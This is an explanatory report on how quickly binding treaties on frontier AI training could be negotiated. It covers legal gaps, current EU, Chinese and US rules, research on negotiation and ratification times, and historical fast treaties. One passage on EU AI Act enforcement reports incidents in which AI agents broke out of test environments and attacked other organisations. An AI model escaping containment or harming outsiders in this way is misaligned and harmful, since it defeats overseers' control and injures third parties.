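# Can treaties on frontier AI be negotiated quickly, and do legal gaps help or hinder?

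## What is a legal gap, and what law covers frontier AI now?

Could governments quickly agree on binding rules for the most capable AI systems, and does the current lack of such rules help or hinder them? A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these systems, but the results affect people in every country.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs. Deployment is when a developer lets other people use the trained model. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the training or deployment of frontier models. This is a legal gap, the absence of a binding international rule that deals specifically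 with an activity.

### How a treaty comes to bind

No world parliament exists to fill such gaps, so states make most international rules themselves, mainly through treaties. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whether they call it a convention, a protocol or a pact.

A treaty usually starts as a proposal, which any government or expert group can make and which commits nobody. The first formal step is the negotiating mandate, a decision by states, often in the United Nations or a regional organisation, to start writing a binding text. Delegations then draft the text and adopt it once they have settled the wording, but adoption still binds no one. Each state then decides whether to sign, which signals that it intends to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it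 decides whether to ratify. A state gives its final consent by ratifying, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature (in the United States, two thirds of the senators present). The treaty usually enters into force, and so becomes binding, once a set number of states have ratified it.

A treaty can get through the early stages and still stall in the later ones. States adopted a complete ban on nuclear test explosions in 1996, but 44 named states must ratify it before it can enter into force. Several have not, so thirty years later it is still not in force. The time a treaty took therefore depends on which of these stages the count starts and ends with.

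Two other kinds of norm matter for AI. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and pledges that states or companies adopt without binding themselves legally. The standard AI example is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Figueroa, 2025) points out that the Recommendation has no binding force. Customary international law binds states without a signed agreement. It arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires or permits it.

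### The default rule

The usual answer to what a state may do when neither treaty nor custom covers a matter comes from the *Lotus* case, which began with a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving its courts jurisdiction, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it.

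The case went to the Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The judges divided six to six, and the president's casting vote decided for Turkey. The majority reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, expressed in conventions or generally accepted usages, and concluded: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." Lawyers have since condensed this into the Lotus principle, that states may do whatever no rule forbids. Under that principle, a government breaks no international rule merely by letting a company train a model of any size.

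The same judgment contains a second default that matters as much for AI. A state may apply its laws to things done abroad, but it may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it. The European Union can therefore write rules for American companies that sell in Europe, but cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas unless the United States agrees. This is why verification, in which parties to an agreement check on one another, depends on consent.

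Critics have long thought the Lotus principle too crude. The best-known attack is *Declaration of Judge Simma* (Simma, 2010), written when the International Court advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. Bruno Simma, a judge on the court, agreed with the result but called the reasoning "an old, tired view of international law". He objected that the court had inferred lawfulness directly from the lack of a prohibition, treating all acts that are not forbidden alike. He proposed degrees, from the merely tolerated through the permissible to the desirable, and argued that the law can be deliberately silent on an act without approving it.

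Part of the disagreement is about what the 1927 judges held. Serdy (2026), a law-of-the-sea scholar at the University of Southampton, defends the decision but separates the broad principle from the narrow ruling on ship collisions. On Serdy's reading, the absence of a prohibition does not give a state a positive right or excuse a breach of another obligation. Serdy's view and Simma's have much the same implications for AI. A state that hosts a very large training run today breaks no specific rule, but it gains no right to continue, and it may still be responsible under other law if the resulting system causes harm abroad.

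States later overturned the *Lotus* result by treaty. Conventions of 1952, 1958 and 1982 allowed only the flag state of the accused's ship and the accused's own country to bring criminal proceedings after a collision. The first came 25 years after the 1927 judgment, in which the court had described conventions as the way to fill the gaps left by national discretion.

### Three kinds of gap

A "gap" in AI law can mean different things. Sometimes it means that no rule exists at all. For example, no treaty or custom addresses how much computing power a country may use for a single training run.

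More often, general rules exist but nobody has settled how they apply. Nuclear weapons are the main precedent. The book chapter *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization* recounts that when the International Court advised on their legality in 1996, it again followed the *Lotus* approach and looked for a prohibition instead of a permission. The Court found no comprehensive ban on the weapons as such, but it found that the general law of armed conflict applied and that using them would generally violate that law. About fifty years after the weapons were first used, the judges still could not reach a definite conclusion on the case that mattered most to nuclear states, extreme self-defence with the survival of the state at stake.

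In the remaining case, a specific rule exists but nobody can enforce it. This is not strictly a legal gap, although a developer may behave as if it were. Chatham House, a London policy institute, contrasts the €1 billion the EU allocated to implement and enforce its AI law with the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending, which industry estimates put at $527 billion. Regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models themselves and rely on what developers report or on access that developers volunteer.

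The distinction matters to negotiators because each problem needs a different remedy. A treaty can add a missing rule or make a vague one precise, but it cannot by itself provide inspectors. A government with weak regulators will also have trouble keeping its treaty commitments.

### What binds developers today

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding law now in force. It is binding in all 27 member states and applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts a model on the European market. It does not bind the US or Chinese governments, so the international gap remains.

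The Act sets duties largely by how much compute was used to train a model. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, a model generally counts as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times more, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk" and adds further duties, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers above the higher threshold must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or tampering. A company that adapts someone else's model avoids most of these duties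 unless the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, which makes the company a provider, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by the US legal-analysis site Lawfare, ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They address one of Chatham House's complaints, that regulators cannot compel disclosure, but not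 the shortage of money and machines.

The European Commission has moved cautiously so far, and says it prefers to start with technical dialogue with companies and keep its formal powers in reserve. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, some about safety and security and others to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries. In October the Commission wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. No formal proceedings had opened by 4 December, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that they might open that month or in January.

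Those incidents involved the boundary between training and deployment, where the Act is hardest to interpret. Some of its duties apply before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. But the Act regulates products on the market and has exemptions for research, and some lawyers argue that it does not cover a model still in testing. A Commission official accepted much of this argument in October, telling reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would if a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic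 e OpenAI*. No court has ruled on that interpretation.

A company could therefore train a very powerful model, use it only inside its own offices outside Europe, and have few or no obligations to the EU. None of the Commission's new powers lets it stop a training run. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, the systems that rival governments worry about most.

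China's rules are structured similarly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures set some conditions on training data but exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public.

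The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports from developers training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and a year later signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds safety duties for the largest models. Governments have found it easier to control release than training, probably because releases are public and happen in markets they already police.

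### Do general duties already fill the gap?

Some legal scholars argue that international law already obliges states to regulate frontier AI, which would make the legal gap smaller than it looks. The fullest case is *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They concede that neither the EU AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI addresses the risk of human extinction, and they look for the obligation elsewhere.

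Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle, which grew out of environmental law in the 1980s. The 1992 Rio Declaration gives the classic version: when serious or irreversible harm threatens, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective action against it. States devised the principle for situations like this one, in which scientists disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle now extends beyond environmental law and has become a general principle of international law, since treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety all draw on it. They cite the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 2011 tied precaution to the duty of due diligence where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

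The second half of the argument comes from human rights law. The right to life forbids states to kill arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people from threats by others, including private companies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied that duty to dangerous activities such as a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes, requiring states to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of such activities. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main civil rights covenant, holds that a state can breach the duty even if nobody dies. Together, the two halves imply that a government that lets companies build a possibly catastrophic technology without supervision is already in breach. Relying on human rights law is also practical because courts and committees that hear such complaints already exist.

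The article's own footnotes show that its legal foundations are less firm than its conclusion. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the principle, argued a year later that in general international law it applies only to the environment. In 2010 the International Court declined to read a precautionary approach as shifting the burden of proof, a shift that would require AI developers to show that their systems are safe. In human rights law, the Committee endorsed precaution when it was discussing environmental harm. Druzin and colleagues also cite its 2022 decision on Torres Strait islanders threatened by rising seas to show that a danger ten or fifteen years away can count. The Committee did consider that danger, but it found no breach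 of the right to life, partly because those years left Australia time to act. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on AI.

Even if a court accepted the whole argument, the duty would fall on states, not companies, so nothing would change until a legislature acted. Human rights bodies give states considerable freedom in how they meet such duties, and Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form regulation should take. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects proposals for international control that would begin at training thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and a state could not derive a specific threshold from the right to life.

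Enforcement of human rights law is weakest in China and the United States, where most frontier models are developed. China signed the civil rights covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not accept individual complaints to the Committee, and it has not joined the American Convention on Human Rights, so the regional court cannot hear a case against it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law and binds every state. That may be correct, but a claimant would still need somewhere to bring the case. The legal gap in both countries is therefore the lack of a court to decide what the general rules require in specific cases.

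The general duties have more modest uses. Some lawyers think the precautionary principle justifies regulation even if it doesn't require it. World Trade Organization judges have accepted that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. This could help a state defend restrictions on foreign AI models against a trade complaint. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, which concerned a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, the law of the sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the plant's risks and cooperate in dealing with them. By analogy, a government worried about a neighbour's AI training runs has a reasonable legal argument for demanding talks, but not for demanding a particular result.

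## How long do treaties take to negotiate?

Negotiations that end in a treaty usually take two to three years from the start of talks to the signing. Researchers have measured this for several hundred agreements, most about trade. India and Sri Lanka settled a trade deal in 26 days, while Australia and South Korea needed almost 14 years. The averages leave out failed talks and the time states take to ratify after they sign.

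### The averages

The widest-ranging data cover multilateral agreements, those among three or more states, on many subjects. Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) records how long the talks lasted for 170 agreements, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) uses data on 168 agreements to test what makes talks longer, measuring from the first written proposal to signature. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, reused her data in 2023 and calculated an average of 2.9 years for agreements since 1945.

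Simonelli found that talks took longer when an intergovernmental organisation such as the UN proposed a security agreement, but were shorter when it proposed an agreement on any other subject. The security talks might have taken longer because powerful states resist security texts that they did not start, or because organisations take up security problems that those states have already avoided. Guest found that security agreements proposed by great powers took 3.2 years on average, slightly above the general figure.

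Trade negotiations are easier to study because there are so many of them. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) used news archives to date the start and end of talks on 88 regional trade agreements signed between 1988 and 2009. The talks took 28 months on average. In *Seal the Deal?*, Lechner and Wüthrich (2016) looked at trade talks since 1990 and found an average of about 912 days (30 months) but a median of about 645 days (21 months). A few very slow negotiations pull the average up, so the median is a better guide to a typical negotiation.

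### More countries and newer subjects

Talks take longer when more countries take part. Moser and Rose estimated that doubling the number of countries makes ongoing talks about 36 percent less likely to conclude at any given moment. If the countries come from more than one region of the world, the chance falls by about half. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. Whether the United States or the European Union took part made no clear difference.

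Global trade rounds, held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and later its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), show the same pattern on a larger scale. In 1947, 23 countries agreed on cuts to 45,000 tariffs in six months. The Kennedy Round of the 1960s took 62 participants 37 months, the Tokyo Round took 102 participants 74 months, and the Uruguay Round took 123 participants 91 months. The Doha Round began in 2001 and had run for over ten years by the time Moser and Rose wrote, when the WTO had more than 150 members. The members have never completed the round as a whole.

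The number of participants cannot fully explain how long the rounds took, because the agenda also grew. The early rounds dealt mostly with tariffs, while the Uruguay Round added services and intellectual property. Two rounds in the 1950s and early 1960s had 26 participants each, but one took 16 months and the other 22. In 1950 and 1951, 38 countries finished a round in seven months.

Lechner and Wüthrich measured how much of each trade agreement was new by counting the provisions that went beyond anything the parties had accepted in earlier agreements. Democracies usually finished faster than autocracies, but this advantage disappeared once an agreement demanded new commitments on 19 percent or more of its provisions. Their explanation is that voters cannot predict how unfamiliar rules will affect them, so elected leaders hold out for exceptions and escape clauses. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*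 likewise links deeper trade agreements to longer negotiations and longer ratification.

A treaty between the United States and China on AI training runs would have only two parties, which the trade evidence suggests would make it faster to negotiate. But nearly every provision would be new to both countries, and they have no earlier agreement on the subject to copy from, which the same evidence suggests would slow them down. Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger for a subject like AI.

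### When the clock starts and stops

The figures also depend on when a researcher starts and stops counting. Moser and Rose count from when governments announce negotiations until they announce a deal, which is often weeks or months before they sign it. Estimates differ even for the GATT rounds. Moser and Rose's paper gives 22 months for the Dillon Round of the early 1960s, while their summary on the economics site VoxEU includes a table from other researchers that gives ten.

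The choice of start date matters most for trade deals that governments abandon and later revive. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, describes the recent trade agreement between the EU and India as the result of 20 years of trying. The two sides stopped negotiating in 2013 and started again in 2022, so counting from the restart gives less than four years.

The length of a negotiation depends just as much on whether the count ends when the parties agree or when the treaty takes effect. *With Brexit in mind, just how long do trade deals take* (Hutt, 2016) reports Peterson Institute for International Economics figures on 20 US trade deals with single countries. Counted from the start of talks, the deals took on average a year and a half to agree and more than three and a half years to take effect. Panama's deal took just over three years to agree and eight and a half to take effect, while Jordan's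 took four months to agree and a year and a half to take effect.

Governments can also negotiate faster by agreeing on less. In April 2025 President Trump paused new tariffs for 90 days and urged other countries to make deals in that time. By early July only two had emerged, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Deals Need More Than Ninety Days* (2025). One was a preliminary agreement with Vietnam, and the other was a five-page agreement with the United Kingdom that was mostly a framework for further negotiations. A 90-day AI agreement would probably also leave the hard questions about limits and inspections for later.

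### From signature to ratification

Ratification often takes longer than the negotiation. Vignoli and Onderco (2024), in *Leader ideology and state commitment to multilateral treaties*, collected ratification dates for 350 treaties deposited with the UN since 1945. Their statistical model predicts that a state takes about seven years to ratify. The estimate is slightly high because 7 percent of the entries in their data are for states that signed but never ratified.

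The average state takes seven years to ratify a treaty, but a treaty that needs only 40 ratifications can enter into force before most states have ratified it. For a treaty on frontier AI training, the ratifications that matter most are those of the United States and China, because the treaty would achieve little without them. Vignoli and Onderco found that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include both countries, ratify faster than other states, contrary to what they had expected. They also found that states take longer when they have more international rivals and when parliament must approve the treaty. Both conditions apply to the United States, where the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

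Onderco and Vignoli (2025) also studied disarmament treaties, in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*. They found that states were slower to join treaties that bound them strictly, but faster to join treaties with precise wording and treaties that gave authority to an outside body, such as an inspectorate or a court. Rivalry slowed ratification here too. If this carries over to AI, a treaty with an exact compute threshold and a competent inspectorate might be easier to ratify than a vague one, although both would take time to negotiate.

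*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible result by comparing how many states signed and how many ratified each of 128 arms control agreements. The gap between the two numbers had no statistically significant relationship with the amount of verification, the presence of dispute settlement procedures or the number of parties. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The result is only suggestive because the team used simple measures and did the work during a two-day research event. They attribute the gap to domestic politics, based on individual cases and earlier research, because their data could not test this explanation.

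The Arms Trade Treaty regulates weapons sales between countries, and by current UN records, 25 of its 143 signatories have yet to ratify it. The United States signed it but did not ratify it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country was withdrawing its signature. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the longer ratification takes, the more likely a new government is to change course. Governments sometimes avoid this problem by making a political agreement instead of a treaty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political agreement, so it did not need a Senate vote, but a later president could also leave it easily.

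### The talks that failed

A more serious flaw in most studies of negotiation length is that they include only negotiations that produced an agreement. A researcher who works backwards from a list of signed treaties misses the talks that collapsed, so the resulting average shows only how long successful talks took. A government deciding whether to start talks also needs to know how likely they are to succeed.

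In *Choosing not to conclude*, Konken (2021) tried to fill this gap for trade by listing every attempt by the United States or Canada to negotiate a trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. She used press releases, archived government websites and leaked diplomatic cables. She counted an attempt if the governments had announced it publicly and held at least one formal round, and classed it as a failure if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no stated plan to meet in the following year. Of 68 attempts, 33 produced no agreement. The failure rate was 50 percent for Canada and 42 percent for the United States (one table in her draft gives 44 percent).

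The failed negotiations were frequent and lasted almost 37 months on average, compared with 22 months for the rest. They involved about ten parties on average, instead of three. Canada negotiated with four Central American countries together for 113 months before giving up and pursuing a deal with Honduras alone. Konken links many failures to changes of government, since new leaders tend to drop their predecessors' projects.

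Her figures allow a rough estimate of the negotiating time behind each trade agreement. The 68 attempts took about 1,940 months in total and produced 35 agreements, or about 55 months of talks per agreement. That is two and a half times the average length of the successful talks. Governments can run several negotiations at once, so the 55 months measure effort more than waiting time, but the usual averages omit much of that effort because they count only successful talks.

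The risk of failure varies by subject. In an earlier paper, *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs*, Konken and Lee (2020) found that about a third of US and Canadian attempts to negotiate investment treaties failed, compared with half of the attempts at trade agreements. Investment treaties are generally narrower and more standardised, which probably helps. No comparable count exists for arms control. Guest looked hard for data on the share of proposed agreements that governments conclude, in any field, and found none. Even Konken's list leaves out proposals that never reached a formal round, and she considers their total number unknowable.

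### A forecast for the United States and China

Guest's 2023 forecast is the most detailed attempt to apply such figures to AI. It concerns an agreement to ban training runs that seem likely to produce powerful systems outside human control, with inspections and monitoring of chips to check compliance. Guest took average durations from five groups of past agreements and weighted each group by how relevant it seemed.

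| Group of past agreements | Average (years) | Weight | Average × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the USSR or Russia | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
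| Weighted average | | 100% | 4.54 |

The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for two fifths of the total. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that allows inspections. Guest counted from the day a state joined the treaty to the day its safeguards agreement entered into force. That period includes ratification and any delay before talks began, while the counts for the other four groups stop at signature. Without the safeguards group, the weighted average is about 3.3 years (2.66 divided by the remaining weight of 0.8).

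The lower figure is a better estimate of the time from the start of talks to signature, but the 9.4 years are still a useful warning about inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required states to have their safeguards agreements in force within 18 months of starting to negotiate them, but richer countries took far longer than that between joining the treaty and accepting inspections. An AI treaty that left its inspection rules to later agreements could face the same delays.

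The five groups also overlap. The great-power security agreements are a subset of the multilateral agreements, so half the weight comes from Simonelli's data, and some nuclear treaties appear in more than one group. Guest acknowledged that the overlap makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

Guest's final estimate was four years, with 90 percent confidence that it would take between two and eight. The four years start when political leaders and the public become so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible. Guest expected frightened leaders to hurry, but thought they might delay while they learned more about which limits would work. Guest gave a 70 percent chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or the parties would mostly be following it informally. Judging by the ratification record, the informal route seems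 much more likely.

Guest published this forecast in spring 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, and did not think concern had yet reached the necessary level. If it had done so that spring, a four-year wait would have ended in 2027. The historical averages have not changed, but Guest's adjustments relied on a view of AI and of relations between the two governments that is now more than three years out of date.

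### What the figures mean for AI

Past agreements give some support to a rough estimate of two to four years from the start of serious talks between the United States and China to a signed treaty, if the talks succeed. A short framework could take much less time, and a treaty open to all UN members would probably take longer. Ratification would take more time, though governments could choose to carry out some measures before the treaty bound them.

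The range is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of studies. Most of the agreements it is based on are about trade, where negotiators can draw on decades of earlier texts. The arms control examples are closer in subject, but they are few and mostly covered government-owned weapons. Private companies own most frontier AI models, so negotiators would have to reach agreement at home as well as with other countries.

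These averages don't measure how likely talks are to begin. Chatham House judges that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both the US and Chinese governments at present. The United States sees no reason to restrict its own industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and training processes. Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at only about 40 percent, even assuming that leaders and the public in both countries had become alarmed and that campaigners were pushing hard for an agreement.

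## What made the quickest treaties quick?

Governments have sometimes finished treaty talks in under a year, and occasionally in weeks, instead of the usual two or three years. Examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident of 1986, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Most had a long history before the final talks began, and in every case the negotiators left out something that would have delayed the talks.

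| Treaty | Earlier work | Final talks | States in final talks | Agreed text to entry into force | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Under 1 year | 12 weeks | 5 | 18 months | Total tonnage of cruisers and smaller ships |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 8 years | 10 days | 3 | 11 weeks | Underground tests |
| Early Notification Convention | 4 years | 26 days | 62 | 10 weeks | Nuclear weapons accidents |
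| Montreal Protocol | 5 years | 9 months | 25 at the start | 15 months | A complete phase-out |
| Landmine ban | 4 years | 11 months | About 90 at the end | 17 months | The main military powers |

The final talks are counted from the opening of the last negotiation to an agreed text. The earlier work is counted from the first official proposal, expert meeting or organised campaign for a treaty on the subject, so its figures are rough. The test ban is the extreme case, with eight years of argument before ten days of drafting. The Montreal Protocol looks much slower if counted from its negotiating mandate. The governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) ordered work on it in May 1985, 28 months before governments signed it. Moser and Rose found that the average regional trade agreement also took 28 months.

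### Battleships and nuclear tests

When nine governments met in Washington on 12 November 1921, no rule limited how many battleships the victors of the First World War could build. The United States and Japan had kept up their wartime building programmes, and Britain had to try to match them. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) attributes the conference to strained budgets, the instability the race caused in the Pacific and public demand for disarmament. Five powers signed the naval treaty, but the United States, Britain and Japan settled its terms.

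Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed a complete plan. The powers would build no capital ships (warships over 10,000 tons) for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix American, British and Japanese tonnage at a ratio of 10:10:6. The rest of the negotiations centered on these numbers. Japan's navy calculated that it needed 70 percent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy's calculations agreed, so it wanted Japan held to 60 percent. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, overruled his officers and accepted 60 percent. In return he obtained a ban on further fortifying American, British and Japanese islands in the Pacific.

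The delegates signed on 6 February 1922. They set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, which Britain wanted to guard its long sea routes, and a race to build them followed. Each government had to tell the others when it began a replacement ship and how large it would be, but nobody could inspect the shipyards.

The test ban started from even less agreement. When the final talks began, the only treaty restricting nuclear tests was the 1959 treaty on Antarctica. Public alarm had grown since March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with almost double its predicted force and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union first proposed a ban in May 1955. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, attribute the years of deadlock that followed to a dispute over inspections. In 1958 an international group of experts took two months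 to conclude that monitoring stations could verify a complete ban. Talks began that autumn and the three nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years, but the United States insisted on inspections that Moscow regarded as cover for spying.

In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests alone, which would need no inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed such tests, refused. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 both sides wanted to reduce tension, but they kept haggling over the number of inspections into the following spring. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave up his demand for a complete ban on 2 July 1963. When the American and British envoys met him in Moscow on 15 July, he also ruled out any inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The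 envoys then agreed to work on a ban covering the atmosphere, space and the sea.

The three governments initialled the text on 25 July. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, because each side could detect other kinds of test from outside the other's territory. France and China took no part, and both later tested above ground. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground testing. The treaty came into force on 10 October.

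### Accidents, chemicals and mines

Before the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments had only soft law on reporting nuclear accidents. In 1982, experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had recommended that neighbouring states agree in advance on what they would report. A later group wrote the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Soviet experts helped write them, yet the Soviet government waited nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl accident.

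The IAEA's board ordered a binding text on 21 May 1986. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and finished two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). Fifty states signed both on 26 September. The notification convention came into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

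The experts almost failed to agree because of nuclear weapons. Iran's expert wanted the duty to report accidents to cover weapons and weapons tests, while the American expert had instructions to oppose even an implied mention of them until the day before the talks ended. The compromise was a separate article under which states "may" report other accidents. All five declared nuclear powers then promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

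The convention has no inspectors, and the government where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it must notify others. It must do so only if the release is likely to cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. For this reason, Italy's expert refused to join the consensus. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay in reporting Chernobyl on a failure to realise that the contamination would spread abroad, and a government could give the same excuse under the convention.

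The Montreal Protocol had a treaty to build on. A working group spent three years preparing the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), also drafted every part of a protocol except the limits on chemicals. The 1985 treaty committed states to cooperate and do research. It was a framework convention, which sets general duties and institutions and leaves detailed limits to later protocols. When talks on limits opened in Geneva in December 1986, scientists had already found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) shows that the delegates from 25 states started with a fifth revised draft. Their three drafting sessions took 14 days in all.

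The negotiators disagreed mainly about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and sprays. The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of perhaps 95 percent, while the European Community suggested a cap on production of two CFCs. They also disagreed about what to measure. The Europeans wanted to limit only production, but they exported about 40 percent of theirs, so they could have kept their own market supplied by exporting less. In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, the American negotiator Robert Reinstein recalled that he and a European colleague worked out over dinner that the treaty would have to limit both production and consumption. Neither had instructions to propose this, so they got a Swedish delegate to do it.

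The original Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1999. Developing countries, few of which took part in the negotiations, got ten extra years. Parties check on one another mainly through annual reports of production and trade. They also agreed to stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so that a country such as South Korea would gain nothing by refusing to join.

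A 1980 protocol restricted how armies could use landmines. States tightened it in May 1996 but could not agree on a ban because the talks worked by consensus. Campaign groups had been pressing for a ban since 1992. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference of about 50 supportive governments in Ottawa by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been negotiated. Austria supplied a draft, and delegates adopted the final text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and did not sign when the others refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign either. The treaty that 122 states signed that December requires annual reporting and allows fact-finding missions, but it has no permanent inspectorate.

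### Testing the causes

If one of the five quick treaties lacked some condition, that condition is not necessary for speed. But a condition they shared may not have sped up the talks, because slow negotiations may have had it too. A fairer test compares each treaty with a less successful attempt on the same subject, and all five have one. The three leading naval powers met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers and failed. The nuclear powers failed to agree on a test ban between 1958 and 1962. States had previously agreed only to guidelines on nuclear accidents, a framework on ozone, and restrictions on mines.

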